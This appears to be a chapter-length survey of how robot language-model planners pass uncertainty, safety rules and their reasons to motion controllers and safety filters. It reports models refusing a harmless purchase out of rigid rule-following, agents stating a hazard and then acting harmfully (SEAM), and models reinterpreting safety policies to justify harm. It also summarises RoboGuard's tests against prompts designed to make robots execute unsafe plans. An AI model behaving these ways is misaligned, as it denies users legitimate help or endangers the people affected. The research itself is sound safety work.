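A planner can also resolve its uncertainty before it sends a command. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that keeps a set of plausible next steps. If more than one remains, it asks a person for help. In the paper's example, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

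In KnowNo, the language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the software records the probability the model gives to each letter. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so KnowNo corrects for that with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers to choose the minimum probability an option needs to be included in the set of plausible answers.

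Suppose an engineer has nine past cases, in which the model gave the right option these probabilities:

`0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.77, 0.68, 0.55, 0.41, 0.12`

The engineer wants the set to contain the right option at least 80% of the time. A new case from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions relative to the nine old ones. In eight of those positions, the right option has a probability of at least 0.41, the eighth-highest value in the list, so the threshold is 0.41. In general, with `N` cases and an accepted error rate `ε`, the threshold is the value in position `(N + 1) × (1 − ε)`, counting from the highest and rounding the position up to a whole number.

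Here is what the robot would do on the coffee errand with that threshold:

| Blue mug | Red mug | Something else | Options kept | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Blue | The robot fetches the blue mug |
| 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.04 | Blue, red | The robot asks |
| 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | Blue | The robot fetches the blue mug |

The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are poor, but a worse model leads to larger sets and more questions. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo would have asked for help in 86% of kitchen tasks, compared with 67% for the stronger PaLM-2L. To make the guarantee cover the whole plan for errands with several steps, Ren and colleagues take the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step in each past errand and set the threshold from those values.

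KnowNo was calibrated on 400 past cases and tested with PaLM-2L on two real robots. One was an arm that sorted food according to a simulated person's tastes, and the other was a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

| | Sorting food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans | 76% | 87% |
| Completed tasks | 74% | 76% |
| Completed tasks if the robot never asked | 38% | 51% |
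| Steps at which the robot asked | 58% | 67% |

The questions clearly helped, but the robots asked them often. On the sorting task, 92% of trials included at least one question. In the kitchen, the plans met the 85% target, but the rate of completed tasks fell below it. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step the planner chooses and that the person answers correctly.

Later work moves the calibration closer to the robot's behaviour. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that checks the actions a robot policy proposes. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses complete task attempts to calibrate the threshold for asking an expert, so the calibration accounts for failures in movement as well as planning.

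### After the question is settled

In KnowNo, the planner passes only the chosen step to a low-level module, which turns it into an action. If the speaker has just answered "the blue one", that settles which mug to take but not whether the mug is full, which the question didn't cover.

Losing the planner's uncertainty matters more when the robot doesn't ask for help. In the first and third rows of the mug table, the controller gets the same command at probabilities of 0.95 and 0.42. The set had one member each time, so the robot didn't ask, and nobody learned of the planner's doubt at 0.42. The guarantee is also an average over all errands, so a robot allowed to be wrong in 15% of cases could make most of its mistakes with hot drinks and still meet its target.

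*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduces the number of questions by changing the model itself. Developers normally train language models without regard to the sets that conformal prediction will later build from their answers. *CoFineLLM* adds a training penalty that applies when the set contains both the right action and its strongest alternative. The software recalculates the threshold at intervals because the model's probabilities change as it learns.

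They trained Gemma3-1B, a small model, to choose among six actions such as "turn left" and "pick up" in a grid world. With a 95% target, the share of steps at which the model needed help fell from 12.7% with ordinary training to 9.7% with theirs. The model finished 49.8% of missions without help, up from 41.2%. On 80 missions in a different grid with unfamiliar objects, the help rate fell from 11.7% to 6%. They also demonstrated some of the plans on a small wheeled robot with an arm. The benefit was larger at an 85% target, where help fell from 3.7% to 1.0% of steps, than at 96%, where it fell from 14.4% to 13.3%.

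The share of correct plans stayed at 98.7% in the main test and rose from 95.1% to 98.1% with unfamiliar objects, although the formal guarantee doesn't extend to missions so unlike the calibration cases. Fine-tuning of this kind doesn't change what the controller receives, but it makes the planner ask fewer questions, so more commands reach the controller without anyone having confirmed them.

### Sending a single score

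The simplest addition to the message is a confidence score, but it only helps if a rule in the controller uses it. In *D-World* (2026), a robot system that tests movements in simulation before making them, the planner outputs an estimate of how likely each movement is to work on the real robot. The system records the estimate and passes it to the module that interprets observations, but the robot makes the movement regardless of its value.

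The score also has to be informative. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on agent tasks of up to 50 steps, again without robots. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in a task.

They also prove that accurate confidence at each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a true 90% chance of success. If the steps fail independently, the task succeeds 35% of the time. If they all succeed or fail together, it succeeds 90% of the time, and if exactly one step fails every time, it never succeeds. A controller that receives "90%" ten times can't distinguish these cases.

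A single score may also merge doubts that call for different responses. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate three things separately: how clear the task is, how familiar it is, and how likely the plan is to succeed. They then combine them:

`uncertainty = 1 − a × (1 − b × ambiguity) × expected success + c × unfamiliarity`

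When `a` is 1 and `b` is 0.5, a familiar but ambiguous task with an expected success of 0.8 gets an uncertainty of `1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6`. A familiar and perfectly clear task with an expected success of 0.4 also gets 0.6. The robot should ask a question in the first case and look for a better plan in the second.

### Separate signals for ambiguity, hallucination and conflict

Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, keep such signals apart. Before any planning, a language model compares the instruction with a map of the home and gives three scores from 0 to 1:

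- ambiguity, for "go to the chair" when there are several chairs;
- hallucination, for "go to the piano" when there is no piano;
- conflict, for a refrigerator in the bedroom when the only one is in the kitchen.

The software also computes a weighted total, `0.3 × ambiguity + 0.4 × hallucination + 0.3 × conflict`. It executes the instruction if the total is at most 0.3, asks for clarification up to 0.7 and rejects anything higher. The total would be unreliable on its own. Sobczak and colleagues point out that an instruction with a hallucination score of 0.9 and zeros elsewhere gets 0.36, so the robot would ask for clarification about an object that doesn't exist. An instruction with the highest possible ambiguity and no other problem gets exactly 0.3, so the robot would execute it.

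They therefore check each score against its own ceiling first. A hallucination score above 0.80 or a conflict score above 0.85 leads to rejection, and an ambiguity score above 0.40 leads to a question. Low scores elsewhere can't make up for exceeding a ceiling, just as with a hard constraint on a motion.

The test used 206 instructions for one simulated apartment. Both systems in the table used GPT-5.4-mini and the same tools for querying the map, but only one had the risk scores and ceilings.

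| | Without risk scores | With risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about ambiguous instructions | 58.5% | 87.8% |
| Rejects contradictory instructions | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Rejects instructions about missing objects | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Plans correctly for one destination | 100% | 91.2% |
| Plans correctly for several destinations | 65.6% | 42.6% |
| Chooses correctly between executing, asking and rejecting | 82.0% | 84.0% |

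The risk scores helped most with ambiguity but considerably hurt performance on ordinary tasks. The system asked about or rejected 28% of valid instructions with several destinations. A simpler planner with neither tools nor risk scores made the right choice 85.0% of the time overall, slightly more often than the planners that had them. Sobczak and colleagues set the ceilings by hand, so better-chosen ones might improve the balance.

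The system uses the three scores to decide whether to execute, but doesn't pass them to the controller. If it executes, it produces an ordered list of objects to visit, which is the same whether the ambiguity score was 0 or 0.29. A controller that received the scores could also respond to small doubts, for instance by pausing in front of the mugs before it grasps one.

### Turning disagreement into a cost

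A language model's uncertainty can reach the motion planner as part of its cost function. In Amani, Behesthi and Akhavian's *Bootstrapped LLM Semantics for Context-Aware Path Planning* (2025), a language model rates the danger of each kind of obstacle 16 times on a scale from 0 to 1. The software reweights the ratings at random 3,000 times to approximate the range of answers the model might give. It then reduces this range to one number using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes.

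Suppose a model rates the danger of passing close to the toddler ten times, and CVaR averages the worst fifth of the ratings, which here means the highest two:

| Ratings | Mean | CVaR, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 ten times | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 eight times, then 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 ten times | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The mean is the same in the first two rows, although two of the ten answers in the second row were alarming. CVaR reflects those two answers, so using it would keep the robot farther from the child. But CVaR is the same in the last two rows, even though the model's answers differed from each other in one and consistently indicated danger in the other. Looking again could help the robot when the answers differ, but the single number doesn't show whether they did.

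The number multiplies the usual cost of being near an obstacle:

`cost of a move = distance + γ × sum of [ strength × CVaR × e^(−distance to obstacle) ]`

Here `γ` sets the weight given to all the obstacles relative to path length. Amani and colleagues tested this on a simulated construction site with GPT-4o-mini. The first row shows results for an ordinary shortest-path planner, which ignores the prompt. Distances are in the map's units.

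| Prompt | Danger of forklift | Path length | Closest approach to any obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | none | 65.25 | 0.50 |
| The site is very busy | 0.741 | 88.14 | 7.50 |
| The site is very empty | 0.376 | 71.01 | 4.30 |
| Everything is busy except the forklift | 0.177 | 73.36 | 1.58 |

The model also inferred things the prompt did not state. It rated the pipe storage at 0.528 when the plumbing team had just started work and at 0.237 when the team had left. In a laboratory, a real four-legged robot chose suitable paths when told whether a computer station was in use.

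These results show that context can change a path, but they barely test the protection that CVaR offers. CVaR averages the worst outcomes, and the parameter `α` sets where those begin. At `α = 0.8`, it averages the worst fifth. The experiments used `α = 0.1`, which averages roughly the worst 90% and so stays close to the mean. For the split ratings about the toddler, this setting would give 0.35, the same as the mean. Repeated sampling also doesn't reveal a hazard that the model overlooks every time. The planner gets one number for each kind of obstacle, so two forklifts count as equally dangerous even if only one is moving.

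### Predicted outcomes instead of a choice

Another option is to send a prediction for each alternative and let the receiving component choose. Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, compare this directly with sending a choice. Their study involves no language model, and the message travels in the other direction, from a learned model of what a damaged robot can still do to a planner that selects its route. The comparison of interfaces is still unusually careful, because every version learned from the same recorded experience and had matched tuning.

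The robots were simulated Unitree Go2 quadrupeds and H1 humanoids with up to three weakened joints, extra weight and slippery feet. For each mission, the planner could choose a direct route with three hazardous stretches, a mixed route with one, or a long detour with none, or it could decline the mission. A route counted as feasible if the product of the measured success rates of its stretches was at least 0.7.

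Iqbal and Kumar tested four interfaces:

| Interface | What the planner receives |
|---|---|
| Decision policy | A preference score for each route and for declining |
| Penalised policy | The same, after training with a fixed penalty for infeasible routes |
| Route-outcome model | Each route's feasibility score and travel time |
| Capability contract | The chance of success and travel time on each type of terrain |

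An example with invented figures shows why the message matters. The decision policy gives the mixed route 0.62, the detour 0.25, the direct route 0.03 and declining 0.10. These are scores for which choice is best, and the detour's 0.25 doesn't mean that the robot would probably fall there. With the capability contract, the planner multiplies the chances for each stretch:

- direct, over stairs, boxes and rough ground: `0.71 × 0.85 × 0.68 = 0.41`
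- mixed, over boxes and three gentle slopes: `0.85 × 0.995³ = 0.84`
- detour, over six gentle slopes: `0.995⁶ = 0.97`

If someone now demands more caution, the planner with these predictions switches from the mixed route to the detour. The planner with the decision policy can only require a larger margin between its top-ranked route and the alternatives, and if the mixed route doesn't have that margin, it declines the mission.

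Iqbal and Kumar gave each interface the same limit on how often it could select an infeasible route, so that the comparison would be fair. They set each planner's safety margin on 100 calibration robots using conformal risk control, which limits an average loss and is related to the method in KnowNo. The table shows the percentage of missions that 100 other robots of each type declined, averaged over 20 ways of dividing the training data. The "best penalty" column gives the lowest percentage among four penalties, with the penalty that produced it in brackets.

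| Robot and limit | Decision policy | Best penalty | Route outcomes | Capability contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, 10% | 8.7 | 6.8 (0.3) | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Go2, 5% | 31.8 | 8.2 (1) | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Go2, 2% | 60.7 | 16.1 (10) | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| H1, 10% | 32.4 | 24.8 (1) | 21.4 | 22.3 |
| H1, 5% | 56.6 | 40.8 (3) | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| H1, 2% | 81.8 | 71.5 (10) | 71.5 | 59.9 |

At the 5% limit, the planner rejected about 32% of Go2 missions when it used the plain decision policy and 7–8% when it used either kind of predicted outcome. For H1, the shares were 57% and 35–36%. With no limit, the decision policy agreed with the ideal choice about as often as the outcome models did. Its message was therefore adequate for choosing the preferred option and became inadequate only when the acceptable risk changed.

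A fixed penalty recovered much of the difference, but the best penalty depended on the limit. On Go2, a penalty of 0.3 worked best at a 10% limit, but at 2% it led the robot to decline 55.0% of missions. A penalty of 10 worked best at 2%, but at 10% the robot declined 14.6% of missions, more than twice as many as necessary. An engineer would have to retrain the policy, or keep several, for missions with different limits, while the outcome models needed only a new margin.

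The 5% limit applies to infeasible selections as a share of all missions, including declined ones, and it doesn't limit falls. On H1, the decision policy chose an infeasible route in 4.5% of all missions, or about 10% of those it accepted. For the capability contract, the figures were 4.1% and about 6%. Iqbal and Kumar calculated route results from recorded crossings of single stretches, so no robot walked a whole route. They didn't test a policy that receives the limit as an input. Such a policy might learn to switch to the detour by itself.

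Each damaged robot made two short trial runs on easier ground, and the model used them to rank the hazardous terrains about as well as four attempts at every hazard would have. The two trial runs caused fewer than 0.1 falls per robot, compared with 16 to 18 for the attempts at the hazards.

On the coffee errand, a planner could likewise send Ana both routes with an estimated chance of a spill on each. If the speaker then asked for extra care, or a chair blocked one route, the controller could compare the remaining options without another query. Reliable estimates would be difficult to get, however. Iqbal and Kumar fitted and calibrated theirs on tens of thousands of simulated crossings, while a language model's estimate of a spill would start as a guess that somebody would have to check against real errands.

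## Safety reasons and the conditions attached to them

Estimates of the chance of a spill would help the coffee robot choose between routes, but they wouldn't explain why a spill near the toddler is worse than one near Ana. The planner could instead send a precaution, such as "stay 1 metre from the toddler". A safety rationale is the reason for a precaution, with the conditions under which it applies and lapses. The same rule could have several:

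| Reason for the rule | Ana empties the mug | The toddler is about to fall off a chair | A dog is asleep on the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot coffee could scald the child | The rule lapses | Put the mug down, then help | Keep away from the dog too |
| The child is afraid of the robot | The rule still applies | Help at once | Pass at the ordinary distance |
| A fault makes the robot's arm jerk | The rule still applies | Stay back and call an adult | Keep away from the dog too |

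(For the fear and the fault, assume that the coffee is cold.)

A robot that has only the rule must act the same way whatever the reason for it. Keeping a metre away wastes a little time if Ana has already emptied the mug, but could be much worse if a child is falling. If the danger is hot coffee, the robot can remove it by putting the mug down, and the rule no longer applies. If there is no time for that, the robot has to weigh a possible burn against a possible fall, and the reason alone doesn't determine which risk to take.

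Reasons also help when rules conflict, because the rules alone don't establish which should yield. Suppose a robot has to bring Ana her coffee hot and stay a metre from the toddler, who sits down in the only doorway. If the distance is meant to prevent a scald, the robot should wait, because letting the coffee cool harms nobody. If the distance is only there because the child is nervous, a parent might prefer that the robot pass slowly.

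The reason given for a behaviour can strongly affect what a language model does in new cases. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The examples fitted both reasons, just as the 1-metre rule fits all three reasons in the table.

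A planner may handle exceptions badly even when the purpose of a rule is obvious. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked 303 people and 13 language models about cases such as buying flour for a friend's birthday cake when the price is one cent over the friend's limit. The models almost always refused to buy it, while 92.3% of the people said they would. Training on people's explanations of their decisions made models more flexible, including in unrelated scenarios, although training on plain yes-or-no answers worked as well for one model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less rigid.

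### RoboGuard, from general rules to a checked plan

RoboGuard is a guardrail that derives specific restrictions from general rules. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe how it works:

1. Before the robot starts, a designer writes general rules and describes the robot's commands. The main tests used three rules: do not harm anyone, respect privacy, and avoid hazardous areas.
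2. As the robot moves, it builds a map of regions and objects, with links that show which regions connect and which objects the robot can reach from each.
3. A language model, separate from the planner and shielded from the user's messages, applies each rule to the map. It reasons step by step and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, each with a reason.
4. The software joins the constraints into one formula and converts it into a state machine.
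5. It runs the planner's proposed actions through the state machine. If they satisfy the formula, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise, the safety specification replaces it.

The tests used prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. In simulation, the robot carried out unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the process generating the prompts had access to RoboGuard's internal state. On a real wheeled robot, which was given 35 harmful requests, the rate was 100% without RoboGuard and 0% with it. RoboGuard didn't block any of the safe tasks in simulation or on the real robot.

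The reasoning in step 3 affects how safe the plans are, even though the later steps don't use it. In a separate test, the rate of unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the model had to write constraints without reasoning first.

### What the formula leaves out

An example that Ravichandran and colleagues print includes these constraints and reasons:

| Constraint | Reason, shortened |
|---|---|
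| `G(!goto(ground_21))` | A person is there, and the robot could collide with them |
| `G(!inspect(hammer_1))` | The hammer could cause harm |
| `G(!goto(construction_1))` | The area is a construction zone |
| `G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))` | The doorway is an exit, so the robot must leave it immediately |

The program that checks the plan receives only the constraints. In the doorway example, the reason requires the robot to leave immediately, but `F` means "eventually", so a robot that blocked the exit for an hour would satisfy the formula. The first constraint has no end condition or exception, so it would still forbid the robot from entering `ground_21` after the person had left, or if the person had collapsed and needed help.

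RoboGuard partly makes up for this by writing new constraints as the map changes. In one run, the map contained no people, so the robot could explore freely. When the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept it away. The same process should drop a constraint once its cause has gone, but the published runs show only constraints being added. Ravichandran and colleagues adapted RoboGuard to unusual situations by changing the general rules in advance. For a simulated disaster, the only two rules were to avoid hazardous areas and not to obstruct first responders, so the robot could approach people to assess their injuries.

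They prove that the final plan always satisfies the formula, whatever the planner proposes. They acknowledge that this makes the robot safe only if the formula matches what the designer meant by safety. They trace the remaining failures to missing or unsuitable constraints, for instance when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The map must also be accurate. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, adds that such enforcement can also fail if the system has an inaccurate model of how the robot moves or if no safe action remains. On the coffee errand, if the model overlooked the toddler, RoboGuard could approve a route across the rug and the proof would still hold.

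*EMBGuard* (2026) preserves more of the reason. Its guard model identifies the hazardous object and gives the planner an explanation of the danger, so the planner can add a step to deal with it. But *EMBGuard* doesn't give a motor controller a way to use the explanation.

### Expired rules and validity metadata

A rule can also become wrong after the planner has sent it. *Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026) gives an example from long-running software agents. An agent has a stored instruction to email a vendor after confirming approval. In one history the approval is current, and in another a later decision has replaced it. If the record omits its source, its time stamp, whether anything has superseded it and whether the goal is still valid, the agent can't tell the two histories apart, so it must act the same way in both and will be wrong in at least one.

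The instruction "Stay 1 metre from the toddler" looks the same before and after Ana finishes her coffee, so the argument about lossy interfaces also applies to time. The table shows which of Shen's fields are carried by two robot interfaces, the `NavigateToPose` goal and the set of planner commands in the RoboGuard tests, such as `goto(region)` and `inspect(object, question)`.

| Field | Example on the coffee errand | `NavigateToPose` | Commands in the RoboGuard tests |
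|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A parent made the rule | No | No |
| Time stamp | When the camera last showed a full mug | Only for the target position | No |
| Supersession | The parent has since withdrawn the rule | No | No |
| Validity condition | Only while the mug is full | No | No |

A planner can cancel a ROS goal, but only if it notices that the goal has lapsed.

An expiry time would work well for a wet floor, which dries at a fairly predictable rate, but less well for the coffee, because Ana might finish it in two minutes or leave the mug half full for an hour. A condition such as "while the load weighs more than the empty mug" would suit the coffee better, and a robot arm that can weigh its load could check it.

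Letting a precaution expire can also be dangerous. If the connection to the planner fails and the 1-metre rule times out, the robot may carry a full mug right past the child. A precaution should therefore stay until there is evidence that the danger has gone, though a permission to come closer should expire by default.

Some systems already build such conditions into their software. Peng and colleagues' delivery robot gives an answer less weight as it ages, and COMPASS changes which fruit is off limits as a robot fills its quota. Engineers chose these conditions in advance, so they cover only the changes the engineers expected. Shen's proposal is broader, but it comes from a position paper about software agents that doesn't test whether the extra fields prevent mistakes.

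### When a model names a hazard and ignores it

Sending reasons to the controller would help only if the reasons had shaped the plan. The clearest evidence that a model can write down a hazard and then ignore it comes from agents that operate computers. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks whose danger becomes clear only when the agent combines facts from different screens. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a hot tub session for a client. The client's record says that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another page lists the session at 40 °C.

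In 81 to 87% of the runs in which one DeepSeek model did the harmful thing, its reasoning stated the conflict before the model confirmed. The figure was 50 to 69% for the other reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues assessed this way. The proprietary models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, did the harmful thing in at most 3.6% of runs, although some left many harmless tasks unfinished.

A one-sentence warning was much more effective in the user's instruction than on a screen. Open-weight and flagship models did the harmful thing in 17.5 to 91.6% of runs when they had to combine the facts themselves, and in 1.1 to 22.0% when the user's instruction included a sentence stating the danger.

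Tests with simulated household robots give less direct evidence. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) placed hazards in virtual kitchens and gave models a text description of each scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of the hazards when asked about them, but took the right corrective action in only 60.1% of cases while doing a household task. Separate copies of the model answered the questions and chose the actions, so the copy that acted may never have noticed the hazard.

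Torres-Fonseca and colleagues also had one copy of a model warn another. With Qwen 3 VL 32B, the warnings raised the share of hazards dealt with from 19.7% to 32.5%, even though the model could identify 57.2% of them when asked. Many correct warnings therefore had no effect. *IS-Bench* (2025), by contrast, finds that household agents can largely follow explicit safety goals and that their main weakness is failing to notice risks. The findings may differ because a safety goal specifies the required result, whereas an agent has to work out what to do about a warning.

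General reminders about safety have little effect on policies that control a robot directly. In *SafeStage* (2026), 70.8% of the runs that completed their task were unsafe with the default prompt, and 70.0% were unsafe with a general reminder.

Studies of driving models test more directly whether the written reasoning affects the vehicle's path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited a model's reasoning before the model produced a path. One edit replaced a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the road was clear. Across one set of scenes, such reversals moved the path of a model called AutoVLA by about 2 centimetres more, on average, than a harmless paraphrase did. Blanking the camera images moved it by 2.37 metres. The reversals moved the path of another model,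 Alpamayo-1.5, by 60 centimetres, and blank images moved it by 3.28 metres.

They also checked whether the models' paths matched unedited outputs that described a planned move to the left or right. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155. AutoVLA's words usually matched its path even though changing the words barely affected the path, perhaps because both depended on the same images and driving instructions. An engineer therefore can't infer from a good match that the stated reason caused the action.

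Other studies also found that the link is weak. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), inserting contradictory reasons left the paths nearly unchanged as long as the models had camera images or a record of the car's motion. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found in *More Than Meets the Eye?* that removing the written reasoning changed planning scores only slightly.

There is still little direct evidence about hazards and robots. *SEAM* involves no robot, and the driving studies mostly concern manoeuvres in general. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot policy's written plan and the result of its actions the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". But none of these studies measures how often a robot's planner mentions a hazard and then sends a separate controller a plan that doesn't account for it.

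### Should the controller receive only simple rules?

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, provide some support for the view that reasons belong in the planner and that the controller should get simple rules. They tested ten models on rare traffic situations such as accidents and road closures. Depending on the model, the planned path left out at least one action stated in the reasoning in 50 to 97% of scenarios.

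Wagner and colleagues then extracted the stated actions, such as slowing down and steering slightly left, and used a simple motion model to turn them into a path. This improved the planning scores of eight of the ten models. The exceptions were two Alpamayo models, the best planners in the test, whose own paths were better than those built from their stated actions. Wagner and colleagues call it a "principled design" to have a language model choose actions and conventional software carry them out. The scores measure the quality of planned paths, without simulating how other road users would react.

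Simple rules are also easier to test. An engineer can measure whether a robot stays a metre away from a child, but checking every argument for coming closer would be much harder. Exceptions are difficult even for language models. *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests models that moderate chat conversations, finds that they often apply an exception because one phrase seems to fit, and overlook context that rules it out. A controller with less information would probably do worse.

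A rule without a reason can also be misread, at least by a language model. In another experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining*, models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies to justify harmful actions. Adding explanations cut the rate from 20% to 2% in one model and from 6% to zero in another. Adding more detailed rules of similar total length cut it to 12% and 2%. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* explains most of its guidance so that the model can handle situations the rules don't anticipate, but it also keeps a few hard limits.

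There is a strong case for giving a motor controller simple rules if the rules include their conditions. The controller can follow "Stay 1 metre from the toddler while the load weighs more than the empty mug" without a concept of a scald. If such conditions cover every situation in which the best action changes, the interface is decision-sufficient and sending the reason would add nothing. The planner should still store the reason with the rule, because it will need the reason to decide whether the rule also applies to a dog or a bowl of soup.

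This arrangement works only when the planner has time to revise the rule. A toddler can fall off a chair before a vision-language model has answered one query. Unless an engineer has written an exception for this case in advance, the robot will keep its distance as the child falls.

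## What safety filters can and cannot restore

A rule such as "stay 1 metre from the toddler while the mug is full" only protects the toddler if something applies it to the robot's motion. A safety filter can do this by checking each command before it reaches the motors and changing unsafe ones as little as possible. A language or vision model can send the rule directly to the filter, so the rule can affect the motion even if the planner sends only a destination. The rule still applies when the controller leaves its planned path, as it did at the wet floor.

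### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters use a control barrier function (CBF), written `h`. An engineer defines `h` so that it is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For a robot that must stay at least 0.3 metres from an obstacle, it could be:

`h = distance to the obstacle − 0.3`

The filter limits how quickly `h` may fall:

`rate of change of h ≥ −α × h`

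Here `α` is a positive number that sets how cautious the robot is. Far from the obstacle, `h` is large and the robot may approach quickly. At the boundary, `h` is zero and may not fall any further. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller asked for:

`minimise (command − requested command)², subject to the condition on h`

Suppose the robot drives straight at a stationary obstacle. Then `h` falls at the robot's speed, and the condition becomes `speed ≤ α × h`. If the controller asks for 0.5 metres per second and `α` is 1 per second, the filter does this:

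| Distance | `h` | Highest permitted speed | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.2 | 1.2 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.5 | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.2 | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot starts slowing at 0.8 metres and never crosses the boundary. With an `α` of 0.5, it would start slowing at 1.3 metres. A lower `α` makes the approach gentler but leaves the boundary at 0.3 metres, so keeping the robot permanently farther away requires a different `h`.

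If the obstacle moves towards the robot at 0.3 metres per second, `h` falls at the sum of the two speeds, and the limit becomes `α × h − 0.3`. At a distance of 0.5 metres and an `α` of 1, the limit is −0.1 metres per second, so the robot has to back away.

A robot that starts in a safe state and always meets the filter's condition stays in safe states. The proof of this assumes perfect knowledge of the robot's state and how it moves. *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, a Caltech thesis, warns that these assumptions rarely hold outside the laboratory and that breaking them can lead to "false confidence and catastrophic safety failures".

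### A cushion and a toddler

The `h` above depends only on distance. A cushion and a toddler in the same place give the same `h`, so the robot passes both in the same way. *Safe-SAGE* (Yang, Bena and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters "semantically blind". A wide margin around everything would protect the toddler but might prevent the robot from crossing a furnished room.

*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) varies `α` instead. A vision-language model looks at the camera image and rates, from 0 to 1, how strongly the robot should yield to what is ahead. To save time, the software averages the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, rather than waiting for a written answer. This takes 0.158 seconds per image, while the filter runs 60 times a second using the latest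 rating. A cap based on distance and speed limits how boldly the robot can act on a wrong rating.

With the obstacle's position and shape held fixed, the robot stayed 0.405 metres farther from a person than from a harmless object. With filters that used no images, it stayed the same distance from both.

Changing `h` as well has a larger effect on where the robot may go. *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enlarges risky objects in the map used to compute `h` and lowers `α` near them. People steered a small robot past a basketball and a dog, 12 times each. The robot's closest approach averaged 0.14 metres to the ball and 0.41 metres to the dog.

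In a simulated test around objects labelled high-risk, the larger margins cut the collision rate from 14.6% to 11.6%, but the robot covered only 53% of the distance to its goal instead of 67%. The test assigned risk by object size, so it measures the effect of the margins, not any judgement about danger. Zhang and colleagues assume someone has chosen the margins in advance, and Yang and colleagues tune theirs by hand for each class of object.

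### Rules that depend on what the robot holds

None of these filters takes account of the robot's own load, which is where the danger on the coffee errand comes from. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built one that does, for a robot arm. The software first makes a labelled three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 camera images. GPT-4o then considers the object in the gripper together with each object in the scene, and proposes three kinds of constraint:

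- Spatial relations, such as not moving a cup of water above a laptop. The software fits a smooth shape around the laptop, extends it upwards beyond the arm's reach and makes `h` negative inside it. It can handle 12 relations, including "under" and "around".
- Cautious behaviour near certain objects. The software reduces how fast `h` may fall there. In one demonstration, the usual limit was `h²` and the cautious limit a quarter of that.
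- Pose, such as not tilting a cup. The software adds a penalty for turning the gripper away from its orientation at pick-up.

The filter computes a safe command 45 times a second. It strictly enforces the spatial relations, the cautious limits, and limits on collisions and joint movement. It treats the pose rule as a soft penalty because a strict version could leave the arm with no permitted command. Keeping the mug upright would therefore be the only precaution on the coffee errand that the filter doesn't guarantee. With a cup of water in the gripper, the arm still rotated, though its typical rotation speed was 75% lower than with a dry sponge.

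In the main test, people steered the arm, with five runs for each combination of scene and object. For some of these combinations, the table shows the percentage of time the arm was breaking a constraint, counting forbidden regions, collisions and joint limits but not tilt.

| Objects in the scene | Object held | No filter | Filter without semantic rules | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
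| Books | Cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
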